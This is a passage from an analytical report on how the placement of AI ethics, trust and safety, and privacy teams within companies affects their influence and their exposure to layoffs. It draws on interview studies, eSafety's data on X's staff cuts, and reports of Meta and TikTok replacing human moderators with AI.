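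Companies usually move an ethics team to bring it closer to the product, but a team that changes departments may lose the contacts through which it used to hear about problems, even if it sits nearer to some engineers. Its influence could easily fall for several months even if the new position is better in the long run, in which case someone who judged the move after one quarter would reach the wrong conclusion. A company that reorganises every year may move the team again before it benefits from the new position.

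Economic pressure can reduce influence before anyone loses a job. In interviews with Ahlawat and colleagues, participants said that some product teams stopped working with them when pressure to release products grew. Ethics teams cut back their plans because colleagues saw the work as optional. One interviewee said that the work "can be wiped out overnight". Another described a company that laid off a senior full-time AI ethics employee and informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

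People who have lost or left responsible AI jobs are hard for researchers to find. They change their job titles online, and former colleagues may stop recommending them for interviews. Some people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020, so a study that began a year later might have missed them. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

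Accounts from people who did not take part could change these findings. One man who did take part had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who had to speak up if a serious problem came to light around a launch, and he had no protection. If embedded staff who object tend to leave, while those who get on well with the product team stay, interviews with current staff will make embedding look more comfortable than it is.

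Ahlawat and colleagues reduced this problem by accepting anyone who had worked in the field within the previous three years. But they found many of their participants by searching LinkedIn for terms such as "AI ethics" and "responsible AI". An engineer who tests a product for bias under an ordinary job title wouldn't appear in that search. Interview studies may therefore miss many embedded staff for the same reason that newspapers do.

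### Confidence in compliance

No single reporting line dominates in the *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Departments in charge of AI governance most often reported to the general counsel (23%), the chief executive (17%) or the chief information officer (14%), and the remaining 46% had some other arrangement. Legal placements may be less common than these figures suggest, because an association of privacy specialists probably reaches more companies with strong legal and privacy departments.

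The same report gives a rare comparison between placements. Where the privacy function led AI governance, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, compared with 52% overall. The overall figure includes the privacy-led organisations, so the gap between them and the others must be wider than 15 points. If they made up a quarter of the sample, 47% of the other respondents would be confident.

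Privacy staff have some reason to be confident, because many of them have already implemented the GDPR, a large European technology law. But a company that gives AI governance to its privacy office probably already had a capable one, and it might have been just as confident if it had given the job to its engineers.

Confidence in compliance is also a poor proxy for influence. Someone can be sure that the company will have the right documents ready while knowing that no product has ever changed because of them. People who hear about few problems may be the most confident. The director who had never needed the fairness team told Ali and colleagues that his company was well managed and that fairness issues rarely surfaced, but academics had criticised his part of the business several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

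Asking whether anyone acted on the advice would be more useful. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in which 80% said that some of their recommendations were never put into effect. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because an auditor with one such recommendation counts the same as an auditor with a hundred. Researchers could learn more by asking how many changes each person had recommended in the past year, how many the company had made, and which department paid the person's salary.

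A difference between departments in such a survey still wouldn't prove that placement caused it. A chief executive who worries about AI might set up a central office and back it in every dispute. The office would look effective, but the same people might have done equally well in the legal department with the same backing. Participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues often credited particular leaders with getting them money and staff. None of the four interview studies separates its findings by placement, and Ahlawat and colleagues did not disclose which company each participant worked for, to protect the participants.

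Researchers could better measure how placement affects influence by following the same people through a reorganisation. Such long follow-ups are possible, since the 161-study review describes a study in which Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners felt that AI ethics had become a more important issue over that time. That change in mood would probably have helped even a team whose placement stayed the same, so a study of a team that moved would also need to follow a similar team that did not.

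## Trust and safety teams: staffing, structure and cuts

Many AI ethics teams are so small that a few more departures can double the percentage cut. Trust and safety teams, which write and enforce an online service's rules against abuse, are far larger. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide, and Meta alone reports 40,000 people in safety and security. A regulator has made X disclose its headcount in several of these roles before and after its layoffs.

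### Who does the work

*Key Functions and Roles*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes how companies usually divide trust and safety work. Content policy staff write the rules on what users may post. Engineers build the software that detects violations and the tools that reviewers use. Operations staff run daily moderation, and if the company outsources it, they often manage the contractor. Public policy staff deal with governments and campaign groups, and lawyers advise on legal risk and handle demands from regulators.

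When a new ethnic slur starts to spread on a social network, a policy writer decides whether it breaks the rule on hate speech, an engineer updates the detection software, and moderators judge the posts that the software can't classify. The policy writer may report to the general counsel or the head of public policy, the engineer to a product group, and the moderators to an outside firm. One round of layoffs can therefore affect staff in several placements, and comparing how they fared holds the chief executive and the market constant, which a comparison of Microsoft's ethics team with Google's can't do.

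But these people also do different jobs. If some are cut and others kept, the reason could be their pay, their skills or how soon anyone would notice they were gone, as well as where they sit in the company.

### Central and dispersed teams

Most large technology companies have a central trust and safety team, according to *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, part of TSPA's curriculum for the profession. On a central team, policy, engineering and operations staff all report to one leader, who may take part in high-level meetings and whom executives can hold responsible. Users get consistent rules across the company's products. But colleagues may see the team as a cost and an obstacle, and leave it out of discussions about new services.

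Under a dispersed model, safety staff belong to the business units. This gives them early access but less independence, as it does for embedded responsible AI staff. Staff in different units may also make conflicting decisions. In TSPA's example, two services at one company build separate tools for reporting abuse, and reviewers who never speak to each other judge the reports differently.

Some central teams try to get both access and independence by forming a sub-team for each product and having each one report to the head of trust and safety.

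Whom that leader reports to also matters. TSPA's guide treats reporting to the chief executive as a sign that safety is a priority. A leader under the chief operating officer may lose when safety conflicts with revenue. One under the chief legal officer may concentrate on compliance and have little direct influence on new products, as organisation theory also predicts. These are practitioners' judgements, and the guide offers no data on how often each problem occurs.

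Facebook once embedded safety staff across its product teams. After scandals over Russian propaganda and the data firm Cambridge Analytica, the company told every product team to set up its own "integrity" team, former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen said in an interview with Jackson (2025) in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*. Allen joined the one for Pages, a product that Russia's Internet Research Agency had used to reach more than 100 million Americans.

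According to Allen, employees had often warned about a problem for a year before bad publicity got their company to act. Strategic contingencies theory would predict this, because the publicity turned a harm to users into a problem for executives. Danielle Citron, a law professor who advised Facebook and Twitter, credited much of the growth in moderation budgets that began around 2014 to advertisers, who had objected to their ads appearing beside rape threats.

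Allen thought companies checked advertisements earlier than other content because many countries legally restrict what firms may advertise. Citron objected that platforms in the United States had claimed legal immunity for advertisements too. If both are right, the pressure to build teams that check advertisements came mainly from laws outside the United States.

### The cuts at X

In June 2023, a month before Twitter was renamed X, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered the company to answer questions about its staffing. The regulator's summary, *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), gives headcounts for 27 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk's takeover, and 31 May 2023. Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* puts the company-wide cut at 80%, the figure used in the last column.

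| Group, worldwide | Before | After | Share cut | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | 80% | 1.0 |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | 78% | 1.0 |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | 52% | 0.7 |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | 12% | 0.1 |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | 30% | 0.4 |

The relative cuts are rough because the 80% figure probably leaves out contractors and may include employees who left after May 2023. Using the 53% estimate for Musk's first round of layoffs instead raises the engineers' relative cut to 1.5 and the contract moderators' to 0.2. With either figure, X cut its engineers at least as much as its workforce as a whole, and its contract moderators far less.

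Seen alone, the 30% total might suggest that Musk largely spared trust and safety, because it doesn't show this split. The total is low because contract moderators, whose losses were small, made up 64% of all trust and safety staff before the takeover and 81% afterwards.

The table has no row for the people who wrote the rules, and public policy staff are a poor substitute because they mostly deal with governments. The policy writers should be among the people left after subtracting engineers and moderators from the total. That group fell by 59%, from 1,063 before the takeover to 438 after it. But the subtraction works only if the total includes everyone in the other rows, which is doubtful because, for Asia and the Pacific, X listed 111 trust and safety staff, including contractors, but 2,014 contract moderators.

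Yoel Roth, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, told Poynter (2023) that about 200 people had once reported to him, directly or through other managers, and that very few remained. He said only one person was left from the core team of policy staff and investigators.

Distance from headquarters made no consistent difference to the depth of X's cuts. The company cut 31% of its employed moderators in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 52% worldwide, but its public policy cuts were about as deep there as elsewhere. In Australia it cut its entire trust and safety and public policy staff, only four people in total.

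All these headcounts come from X, which at first failed to comply with eSafety's order and supplied some of the missing information after the deadline.

### Placement or replaceability

X cut engineers and public policy staff almost equally, so placement probably did not decide who left. Engineers usually report to a product or engineering executive, and public policy staff to a policy or legal one. Organisation theory suggests that legal and policy placements are the safest, but X's public policy staff got no visible protection from theirs.

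Moderators are a closer comparison, because employees and contractors presumably did similar work. X cut 52% of its employed moderators and 12% of its contract moderators. The known difference between the two groups is who employed them, but X's reporting lines aren't public and may also have differed in ways that mattered.

Replaceability doesn't explain the pattern much better. An engineer who understands a company's detection systems is usually harder to replace than a contract moderator, but X cut engineers at nearly seven times the rate of contract moderators.

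Cost is a more likely explanation. X removed 224 engineers. If one engineer costs as much as eight contract moderators, a ratio assumed only for illustration, X would have had to remove 1,792 moderators to save the same amount.

Timing probably also mattered. When moderators leave, unanswered reports pile up within days. Detection software keeps running after its engineers leave but gradually gets worse as abusers change their methods, so a new owner in a hurry to save money may not notice the damage until long after the layoffs. In Hickson and colleagues' terms, the moderators were central but easy to replace, and their centrality seems to have protected them more than expertise protected the engineers.

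Outsourcing can also make employees replaceable. A former Twitch safety worker said in Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs raise new alarms about how platforms protect users* that the company had expanded its use of outside reviewers before laying off its own staff. The worker thought this had made executives comfortable with the cuts. Twitter had 24 contract moderators for every moderator it employed when Musk arrived, so it could lose half of its own moderators without greatly reducing the number of people reading reports.

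### Replacing moderators with AI

In 2025 and 2026, large platforms began cutting more moderators and giving more of their work to AI. TikTok laid off staff in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025 and cut trust and safety jobs again in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The second round also reached Malaysia and Europe. TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* reports that TikTok announced hundreds of moderator layoffs as part of its move to AI.

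AI did not take over all of this work, some of which still needed people. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes hundreds of job losses in Ireland and Spain and adds that the platforms moved some of the activity elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that some of the dismissed TikTok moderators are contesting the decision.

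Meta announced more advanced AI moderation in March 2026. In May it said it would cut 8,000 jobs, some of them in its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays an Axios report that the share would keep growing through the year. Its headline refers to 90% of staff, while APC refers to 90% of moderation. Automating 90% of moderation could replace far fewer than 90% of staff, because the posts that AI can't settle are likely to take people the longest.

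In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams". Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their people, according to the passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). If Meta is about as large as in 2022, when 11,000 jobs made up 13% of its workforce, the 8,000 cuts come to about 9% of staff. Those teams would then have been cut at about five to seven times the company-wide rate. Employees probably mentioned the worst cases, so the average cut for all moderation staff should be lower.

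Reports about Google are much less specific. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) mentions rolling layoffs at Google and other platforms, and Columbia Journalism Review describes deep trust and safety cuts at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Neither gives a headcount by role, so we can't use the Google cuts to separate the effect of placement from that of replaceability.

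The AI cuts are better evidence for replaceability than anything that happened at X. As far as anyone has reported, moderators' place on the organisation chart stayed much the same while the technology that could do their work improved. X kept most of its contract moderators in 2022 and 2023, perhaps because it had no other way to get through user reports, whereas by 2026 Meta and TikTok thought they could use AI instead.

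They also had other reasons to cut. Moderators cost money wherever they sit, and a company with looser rules needs fewer of them even if its software hasn't improved. 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams* notes that Meta had stopped looking proactively for "lesser policy violations". A stronger test would compare cuts to moderators with cuts to the engineers who build the AI. If companies now cut the people who are easiest to replace, those engineers should be much safer at Meta today than their counterparts were at Twitter in 2022. Neither Meta nor TikTok has published the breakdown of cuts by role needed to check this.

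### What happened to users' reports

X told eSafety that its median response time to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets, and from 16 to 28 for direct messages. The delay for direct messages is more worrying because X had no automated tools looking for hateful conduct there, so it relied entirely on user reports.

X had fewer moderators after the takeover, but it also received more reports, at least in Australia. Its figures for that country show about 865,000 reports in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, or roughly 23% more per day. Over the same period, the number of moderators worldwide, including contractors, fell by 13%. If reports grew as quickly in other countries, each moderator had about 42% more to handle, and the increase in reports contributed more to that load than the drop in moderators did.

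Some of the extra reports may have resulted from Musk's other decisions. X reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently all in Australia, and gave none of them additional scrutiny. Of these, 194 had been suspended for hateful conduct. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found that the weekly average of antisemitic tweets in English rose from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 after it, an increase that even a fully staffed team would have had trouble keeping up with.

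X found a breach of its rules in 0.86% of the Australian reports before the takeover and 0.75% after it, a difference eSafety did not regard as significant. The cuts probably explain part of the slower response, but no one can say how much, because X's owner, its rules and which accounts were banned all changed within weeks of each other. Most of the damage from losing engineers may also have come after the period eSafety's figures cover.

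Meta and its critics disagree about whether its moderation got worse. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta said that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees said that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users have more trouble getting a wrong decision reversed. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

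Both sides could be right. Suppose human moderators make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, 80 in English and 20 in other languages. If an AI system makes 57 mistakes in English and 30 in other languages on the same decisions, the total falls by 13%, but people who post in other languages face 50% more mistakes. Checking whether this has happened would require separate error rates for each language, not just Meta's average.

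*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites the outside monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a roughly sixfold rise in the monthly rate. However, Meta introduced the new systems only in March, and the group may have heard about more cases as it became better known. Its figures also don't show how many of the takedowns were mistakes.

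### What trust and safety staff say

Interviews with trust and safety staff mostly describe a profession in decline. For *The end of trust and safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners about the layoffs that began in 2022. They found that layoffs and reorganisations had destabilised the field and that companies had narrowed their teams' responsibilities. They attributed much of this to political pressure and executives' new priorities. One participant, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do".

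Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 people between June 2023 and July 2024 for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026). Participants often felt that colleagues saw them as a cost or as blockers of new products. One said layoffs affected every department but trust and safety was "usually really gutted".

X's 30% total may look mild beside that description because most of the interviewees were current or former managers and directors. They would have seen the cuts to employees more closely than the smaller cuts to contractors, and the employees X cut included four-fifths of its trust and safety engineers. The sample could also make the field look healthier than it was, since all but two participants still worked in the technology sector.

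Researchers disagree about whom these staff think they work for. Shulruff and Menking found that the most common motive was protecting users, and they contrast this with earlier research by Denyer Willis, who concluded from 64 interviews that staff mainly protect their companies. Placement could plausibly explain some of the disagreement, because a lawyer and an abuse investigator have different duties, but Shulruff and Menking don't compare answers by department.

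Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*, interviewed 19 people and concluded that trust and safety staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their job properly. They recommend that companies embed the work in product design. Like TSPA's advice, this is reasonable, but they did not test whether embedded staff have more authority than central staff.

Another view is that the profession is surviving by changing its purpose. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) argues that companies are shifting the work towards legal compliance and that paperwork has replaced collaboration on safety. Practitioners at TrustCon, the profession's main conference, similarly complained to Techdirt that regulators were turning trust and safety into "a compliance function". This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

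Jackson's *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025) considers this explanation alongside a blunter one, that companies are simply following political power. If legal duties now sustain the profession, companies should keep the people who prepare risk assessments and deal with auditors, even while they dismiss engineers and moderators. If companies are following politics, they should cut compliance staff too once governments lose interest in enforcement. The available headcounts can't show which explanation is right, because eSafety's table has no row for compliance staff.

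## Privacy offices: legal backing, placement and cuts

Privacy offices should be fairly safe from cuts if legal duties keep compliance staff in their jobs, because European law requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer and American regulators have ordered some technology companies to run privacy programmes. Companies have had about two decades to try placing these offices in different parts of the organisation. Researchers have interviewed both the heads of these offices and the engineers who should be taking their advice, and the two groups describe very different workplaces.

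### From side task to standing office

In a 1994 study of seven American companies, H. Jeff Smith found that executives seldom considered privacy when they made important decisions about technology. Middle managers had to decide how to handle it, and one said that they usually didn't know the right answer and would "just try something".

By 2012 many large companies treated privacy as a profession. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, describe chief privacy officers, specialist training and certificates, and an IAPP membership of more than 12,000. In a 2005 survey they cite, 84% of privacy professionals had full-time privacy roles and half were directors or above. Reporting lines varied, with 42% saying their department reported directly to a top executive and 25% saying it reported to the general counsel.

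This came about through federal enforcement and state laws, without a general privacy law from Congress. In 1995 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began holding workshops on online privacy. It later used its general power over "unfair and deceptive" practices to pursue companies that mishandled data. Forty-five states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their private information had leaked. Lapses that outsiders would once have missed became news, and boards began to ask about them.

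### What chief privacy officers reported

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what companies did about privacy in practice. They began in the United States with *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), the first study of corporate privacy management in fifteen years, then studied companies in Germany, Spain, France and the UK. Most of their interviews were with the heads of privacy at large companies, whom they talked to for around two hours each between 2008 and 2012. They also read organisation charts and internal documents. They told Solove, a privacy law scholar, that they had interviewed regulators too, and engineers and other staff at the same companies.

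Published counts of the sample range from nine privacy professionals to "almost one hundred interviews", probably because the counts cover different stages and groups. The selection method matters more than the number, because Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders in the field, as named by lawyers, academics, campaigners, regulators and journalists. They did not intend the results to describe companies in general.

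The American officers largely agreed that a company needs both a powerful, fairly independent privacy officer near the top and a network of trained staff inside the business units. The privacy officer could raise privacy when executives set strategy, and the staff could spot problems while a product was still being designed. The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company, including government officials, campaigners and other privacy officers. One officer had 20 people working only on privacy and directed 300 more in the business units. Another had 30 to 40 full-time staff and 400 part-time.

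In some of the companies, each business unit had a privacy lead who took part in its decisions but reported to the chief privacy officer. In others, specialists assigned to a country or region generally reported to another executive. A third group had both a lead who reported to the chief privacy officer and other staff who did not. All the officers thought embedded staff were crucial, but the study doesn't compare how well these reporting lines worked.

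The privacy officers also tried to make the business units responsible for results. One officer said the privacy team's job was to help the business comply, but complying was the business's own job. If the officer heard bad news about a unit, the auditors examined it. This arrangement gives a product director a reason to listen to embedded staff even if the director pays their salaries.

Surprisingly little of the officers' power seemed to come from clear legal rules. "The law in privacy will only get you so far," one said. Because American law left so much open and customers' expectations kept changing, executives couldn't easily tell what a good privacy programme looked like. One officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to define it. This fits strategic contingencies theory well, since the officer was handling an uncertainty that nobody else in the company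 knew how to handle.

The comparison between countries suggests the same thing. *The Modern Privacy Function*, by Mulligan and Bamberger, reports that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, which had very different regulations. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) attributes the stronger practices in those two countries partly to more ambiguous regulation. In France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, companies tended to focus on compliance procedures and did less to build privacy into their business. The five countries studied differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of ambiguity, and the interviews took place before the GDPR came into force.

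A study of admired offices also can't show how often the same structure fails elsewhere. Suppose 50 companies have a senior privacy officer and embedded staff, but the arrangement works well at only 10. If experts name those 10, interviewers will hear that the structure works and won't learn about the 40 companies where it doesn't.

### What engineers saw

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman, a law professor and sociologist, interviewed engineers and other technologists about how they considered privacy in their work, along with lawyers who wrote privacy notices. If companies had spread privacy expertise as widely as the privacy officers said, the engineers should have encountered some of it.

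Few of the engineers could remember discussing their work with a privacy specialist or lawyer, and several said they had "never once" met one. Eleven interviewees recalled hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, one of them in a five-minute talk. Most worked in teams of engineers led by another engineer and answered privacy questions by intuition.

In-house lawyers said they were available but waited for designers to come to them, which works only if the designers can recognise a problem. One outside lawyer said, "No one wants me talking to an engineer," and dealt mainly with the chief privacy officer and the general counsel.

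Waldman's most detailed example is Google, which created a privacy team in 2010 after several failures. The team's formal structure resembled one of Bamberger and Mulligan's models, with specialists who helped product groups as they worked, but former employees described it as closer to a final checkpoint. They said the team cared mainly about whether hackers could break into a product, and one remembered a manager saying "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Some also suspected that the privacy team did not want to get in the way of new products.

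Google's privacy team fell into a compliance role even though it wasn't in the legal department, so its example isn't evidence against legal placement. Engineers had to clear a design separately with "privacy, legal, and marketing", and the two leaders Waldman names both came from computer security. The engineers' isolation from everyone else explains the team's compliance role better than its reporting line does.

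By contrast, design teams at a large financial services company included a specialist in risk and security, a finance employee and a manager with good contacts in other departments. Engineers said the finance employee had changed the product by explaining how people like him used it. Waldman suggests that a privacy specialist could do the same. That seems likely, although colleagues may find it easier to accept advice that makes a product more useful than advice that stops it collecting data.

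In the later paper *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) applies Edelman's idea of symbolic compliance to privacy, arguing that training, audits and checklists often substitute for protection. Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* draws on 125 interviews over four years. In a 2022 Jotwell review, Paul Ohm calls the book a "respectful corrective" to Bamberger and Mulligan's more optimistic conclusions.

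Privacy impact assessments, which are written studies of what a product could do to people's privacy, show how the decline can happen. In Solove's *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman describes two companies that had reduced the assessment to a small chart on engineers' desks. At one of them, engineers had instructions to "just check 'no'" in every box. The lawyers and privacy staff who wrote the chart said they had to make it easy for people who didn't understand privacy.

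Privacy staff also tended to describe risks to the company, such as a fine or a lawsuit, instead of risks to its customers. Waldman concedes that this helps, because executives listen to privacy staff when the company could be fined 4% of global revenue. The two kinds of risk often overlap. But if a practice harms customers and is unlikely to lead to a fine, a company that assesses only its own risk will rate the practice as safe.

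Other privacy lawyers think Waldman goes too far. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), Al Gidari said it was "a false conclusion" to say that assessments weren't working. Solove accepts many of the criticisms but believes privacy programmes are generally good. Waldman's 2018 article recommended changes to company structure that would help privacy spread, but in the later interview with Solove, Waldman saw no way for an internal programme to hold a company to account.

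### Why the two accounts differ

The officers and the engineers could both be describing the same company accurately. If the officer with 300 people in the business units works at a company with 1,000 engineering teams, and each of those people covers a different team, 70% of the teams have no privacy staff. The officer can still truthfully say that privacy staff work throughout the business, even if engineers on those teams have never met one.

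The two studies found their engineers in different ways, which would widen the gap between their results. Bamberger and Mulligan talked to engineers responsible for carrying out privacy policy, who are the most likely to know about it, while Waldman talked to technologists who often had no such responsibility. A fairer comparison would be to pick engineers at random from one company's staff list and count how many had changed a product in the past year because of a privacy specialist.

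The two sides agree more about embedding privacy specialists in business units than their reputations suggest. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed wanted specialists there, and Waldman blamed much of the failure he described on keeping them out. Neither side's research gives much support to a legal or privacy department that waits for product teams to bring it their products.

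Bamberger and Mulligan disagree more seriously with Waldman about ambiguous law. They argue that ambiguity made companies depend on a skilled officer and think beyond the minimum, while Waldman argues that it let companies interpret the law for themselves in ways that demanded little of them. Both effects can occur together, because ambiguity may give the privacy officer power without determining how the officer uses it. An officer who defines a good programme as one that earns customers' trust will have a different effect from one who defines it as a complete set of forms, though both may be equally secure in their jobs.

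Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong intervention from regulators were better at building privacy into their designs. Google doesn't fit this pattern well. A 2011 agreement with the FTC required it to run a "comprehensive privacy program", but former employees who described the company between 2010 and 2016 saw little effect on their work. This suggests that requiring a company to create a privacy team may not be enough to give the team influence.

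Executives' attitudes complicate both accounts. Waldman compared two large technology companies, only one of which had leaders who took privacy and social responsibility seriously. Engineers at that company were willing to delay or cancel a product that fell short of its privacy standards, while those at the other struggled to say what privacy meant. Waldman also cites a 2017 study by Ayalon and colleagues, which found that a company's general attitude to privacy influenced designers more than its formal policies did. As with AI ethics offices, a privacy structure may therefore get credit for what a committed chief executive achieved.

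### Legal department or data strategy

In opinion pieces for the IAPP, practitioners have argued about where privacy should sit in a company. Noga Rosenthal argues for legal or compliance in *Where should privacy sit within an organization?* Rosenthal is both general counsel and chief privacy officer at the advertising company Ampersand, and so works under the arrangement the article recommends.

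Rosenthal mainly argues that a privacy officer's place in the company can create conflicts of interest. Human resources holds employees' health and disciplinary records, so an officer who reports to its head has to inspect her own boss. An officer under the technology chief may have to resist the people who want to use data more boldly. Security staff have a less obvious conflict, but they may treat privacy as only a matter of keeping data safe, and a company can also break the law by collecting data it should never have had.

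Lawyers can interpret privacy rules and handle regulators' inquiries. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps certain legal advice confidential, may also help staff discuss a serious problem frankly, but it can help a company keep an embarrassing finding from the people it affects. A general counsel's duty is to protect the company, so placing the privacy officer in the legal department frees her from the product director's interests and ties her more closely to those of the company as a whole.

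Roy Kamp, a legal director at the software company UKG, takes the opposite view in another article for the IAPP. Kamp thinks companies too often hide the privacy office in legal, compliance, IT or security, where it can't influence how they use data. He argues that it should be at the centre of data strategy, close to product, sales and marketing. There it could answer customers' questions quickly, which would help sales, and raise concerns about an AI product before the design was fixed. His view deserves some weight because he works in legal himself and is arguing for moving privacy away from the lawyers.

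Kamp's proposal would give the sales department a reason to defend the privacy office in a bad year. But a sales director benefits from answers that reassure customers, and will find privacy staff much less useful when they report that the product shouldn't be sold.

Rosenthal and Kamp disagree less than their headlines suggest. Rosenthal says it is valuable, perhaps essential, to embed privacy specialists in technology teams, and objects only to putting the whole function under the technology chief. Kamp excludes the data protection officer from the argument because European law already requires that person to be independent. Under either position, a company could separate independent oversight from everyday advice. Spencer Stuart's *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* reports that some companies have divided privacy between legal and operational groups, and that more of the staff,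 including some leaders, are not lawyers. As an executive search firm, Spencer Stuart sees many senior appointments, but it doesn't say how many companies have made the change.

Both articles rely only on experience and examples. *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (Samarin, Narla and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide. It draws on interviews with 27 privacy engineers in the United States, conducted between late 2023 and late 2024. Privacy engineers are technical specialists who turn legal requirements into changes to software, and those interviewed worked in several departments. Those in legal teams found it easier to use regulatory requirements as an argument but struggled when they proposed technical changes. Engineers who worked in engineering departments could influence how systems worked more easily, but found it harder to get approval from legal experts.

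This is the most direct comparison of placements in the privacy research, and it matches the predictions of organisation theory fairly closely. But it is brief, and Samarin and colleagues don't say how many participants worked in each department or how often their proposals succeeded. Half the participants worked for organisations with at least 100,000 people, where an engineer may have to persuade several layers of management whichever department she works in. Even so, the finding strengthens the case for leaving such engineers in product groups and giving them quick access to a lawyer.

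### What a legal duty protects when posts go

These studies are about how privacy offices work and contain little on layoffs, but they show why a strong legal duty may protect a programme without protecting many of its staff. The FTC agreement with Google required a comprehensive programme, and the GDPR requires records, assessments and, in many companies, a data protection officer. A company can cut many of its privacy staff and still have all of these.

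Outside vendors make such cuts easier. Waldman told Solove that big companies had handed much of their GDPR work to vendors, who sell forms that are more than half complete and software that keeps records automatically. Vendors also sell templates for whole privacy programmes. A company that buys one can replace its compliance staff more easily, much as Twitch's moderators became easier to replace when Twitch expanded its use of outside reviewers.

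Suppose the imagined recruitment software company has annual revenue of $2 billion and a privacy office of ten people who cost $200,000 each. Dismissing five would save $1 million a year. The maximum GDPR fine, 4% of revenue, would be $80 million. On those figures alone, keeping the five saves money if they reduce the yearly chance of the maximum fine by more than 1.25 percentage points.

They may well do that if regulators examine products. If regulators look only at documents, the remaining five people and a vendor's software might protect the company almost as well, and the dismissed staff would have been worth keeping only for its users' sake. So how many jobs a legal duty protects depends on what regulators check. A company has a reason to employ people who can change products if inspectors ask which products changed after an assessment.

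Privacy staff can also look unnecessary when they succeed. Some privacy engineers told Samarin and colleagues that their employers judged them by the absence of incidents, which is hard to credit to any one person. With few exceptions, the engineers described their evaluations as informal. They also said that privacy sometimes got attention only after an incident or a regulator's inquiry. If budgets follow the same pattern, a privacy office will be safest from cuts just after one of these events.

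An executive who might face criminal charges has a reason besides profit to defend a team's budget. One participant, an engineer, thought that companies took security more seriously than privacy because the head of security "can land up in prison", while the consequences of a privacy failure were less certain. This is one person's impression, though, and personal liability might also produce more defensive paperwork.

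Waldman has called for stronger employment protection for privacy workers, whose jobs the book describes as precarious, and for a union to represent them. These measures would protect workers directly instead of relying on the company's duty to protect them, and would matter most to someone who objects to a product. Ohm's review describes what Waldman calls the "access trap", in which privacy staff are selective about what they object to because colleagues may stop inviting them to meetings if they complain about everything. Staying quiet for this reason preserves their access, but the company then gets fewer of the warnings it needs from them.

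### AI work on the privacy office's desk

Many privacy offices are now taking on AI governance. In the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, 68% of privacy professionals said they had taken on AI governance responsibilities, according to Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*. The figure doesn't show how much of their time the work takes or whether their employers hired anyone to help.

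Privacy staff already assess risks, check suppliers, document decisions and ask whether a company is using data for the purpose it stated when it collected them. Some of their profession's older methods also address unfair treatment by automated systems. A company can therefore assign responsibility for AI quickly by giving it to the privacy office, which gains a new reason to exist if executives lose interest in its old one. Equal opportunity specialists survived the 1980s through a similar change of purpose.

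The technical work is harder to transfer. When a customer asks a company to delete her data, a privacy specialist knows how to find the records and which suppliers hold copies. But if the company has used the data to train a model, deleting the records doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The company may have to retrain the model or use specialised methods that many suppliers haven't adopted. The privacy specialist needs to know enough about the system to ask what would count as deletion and how to prove it.

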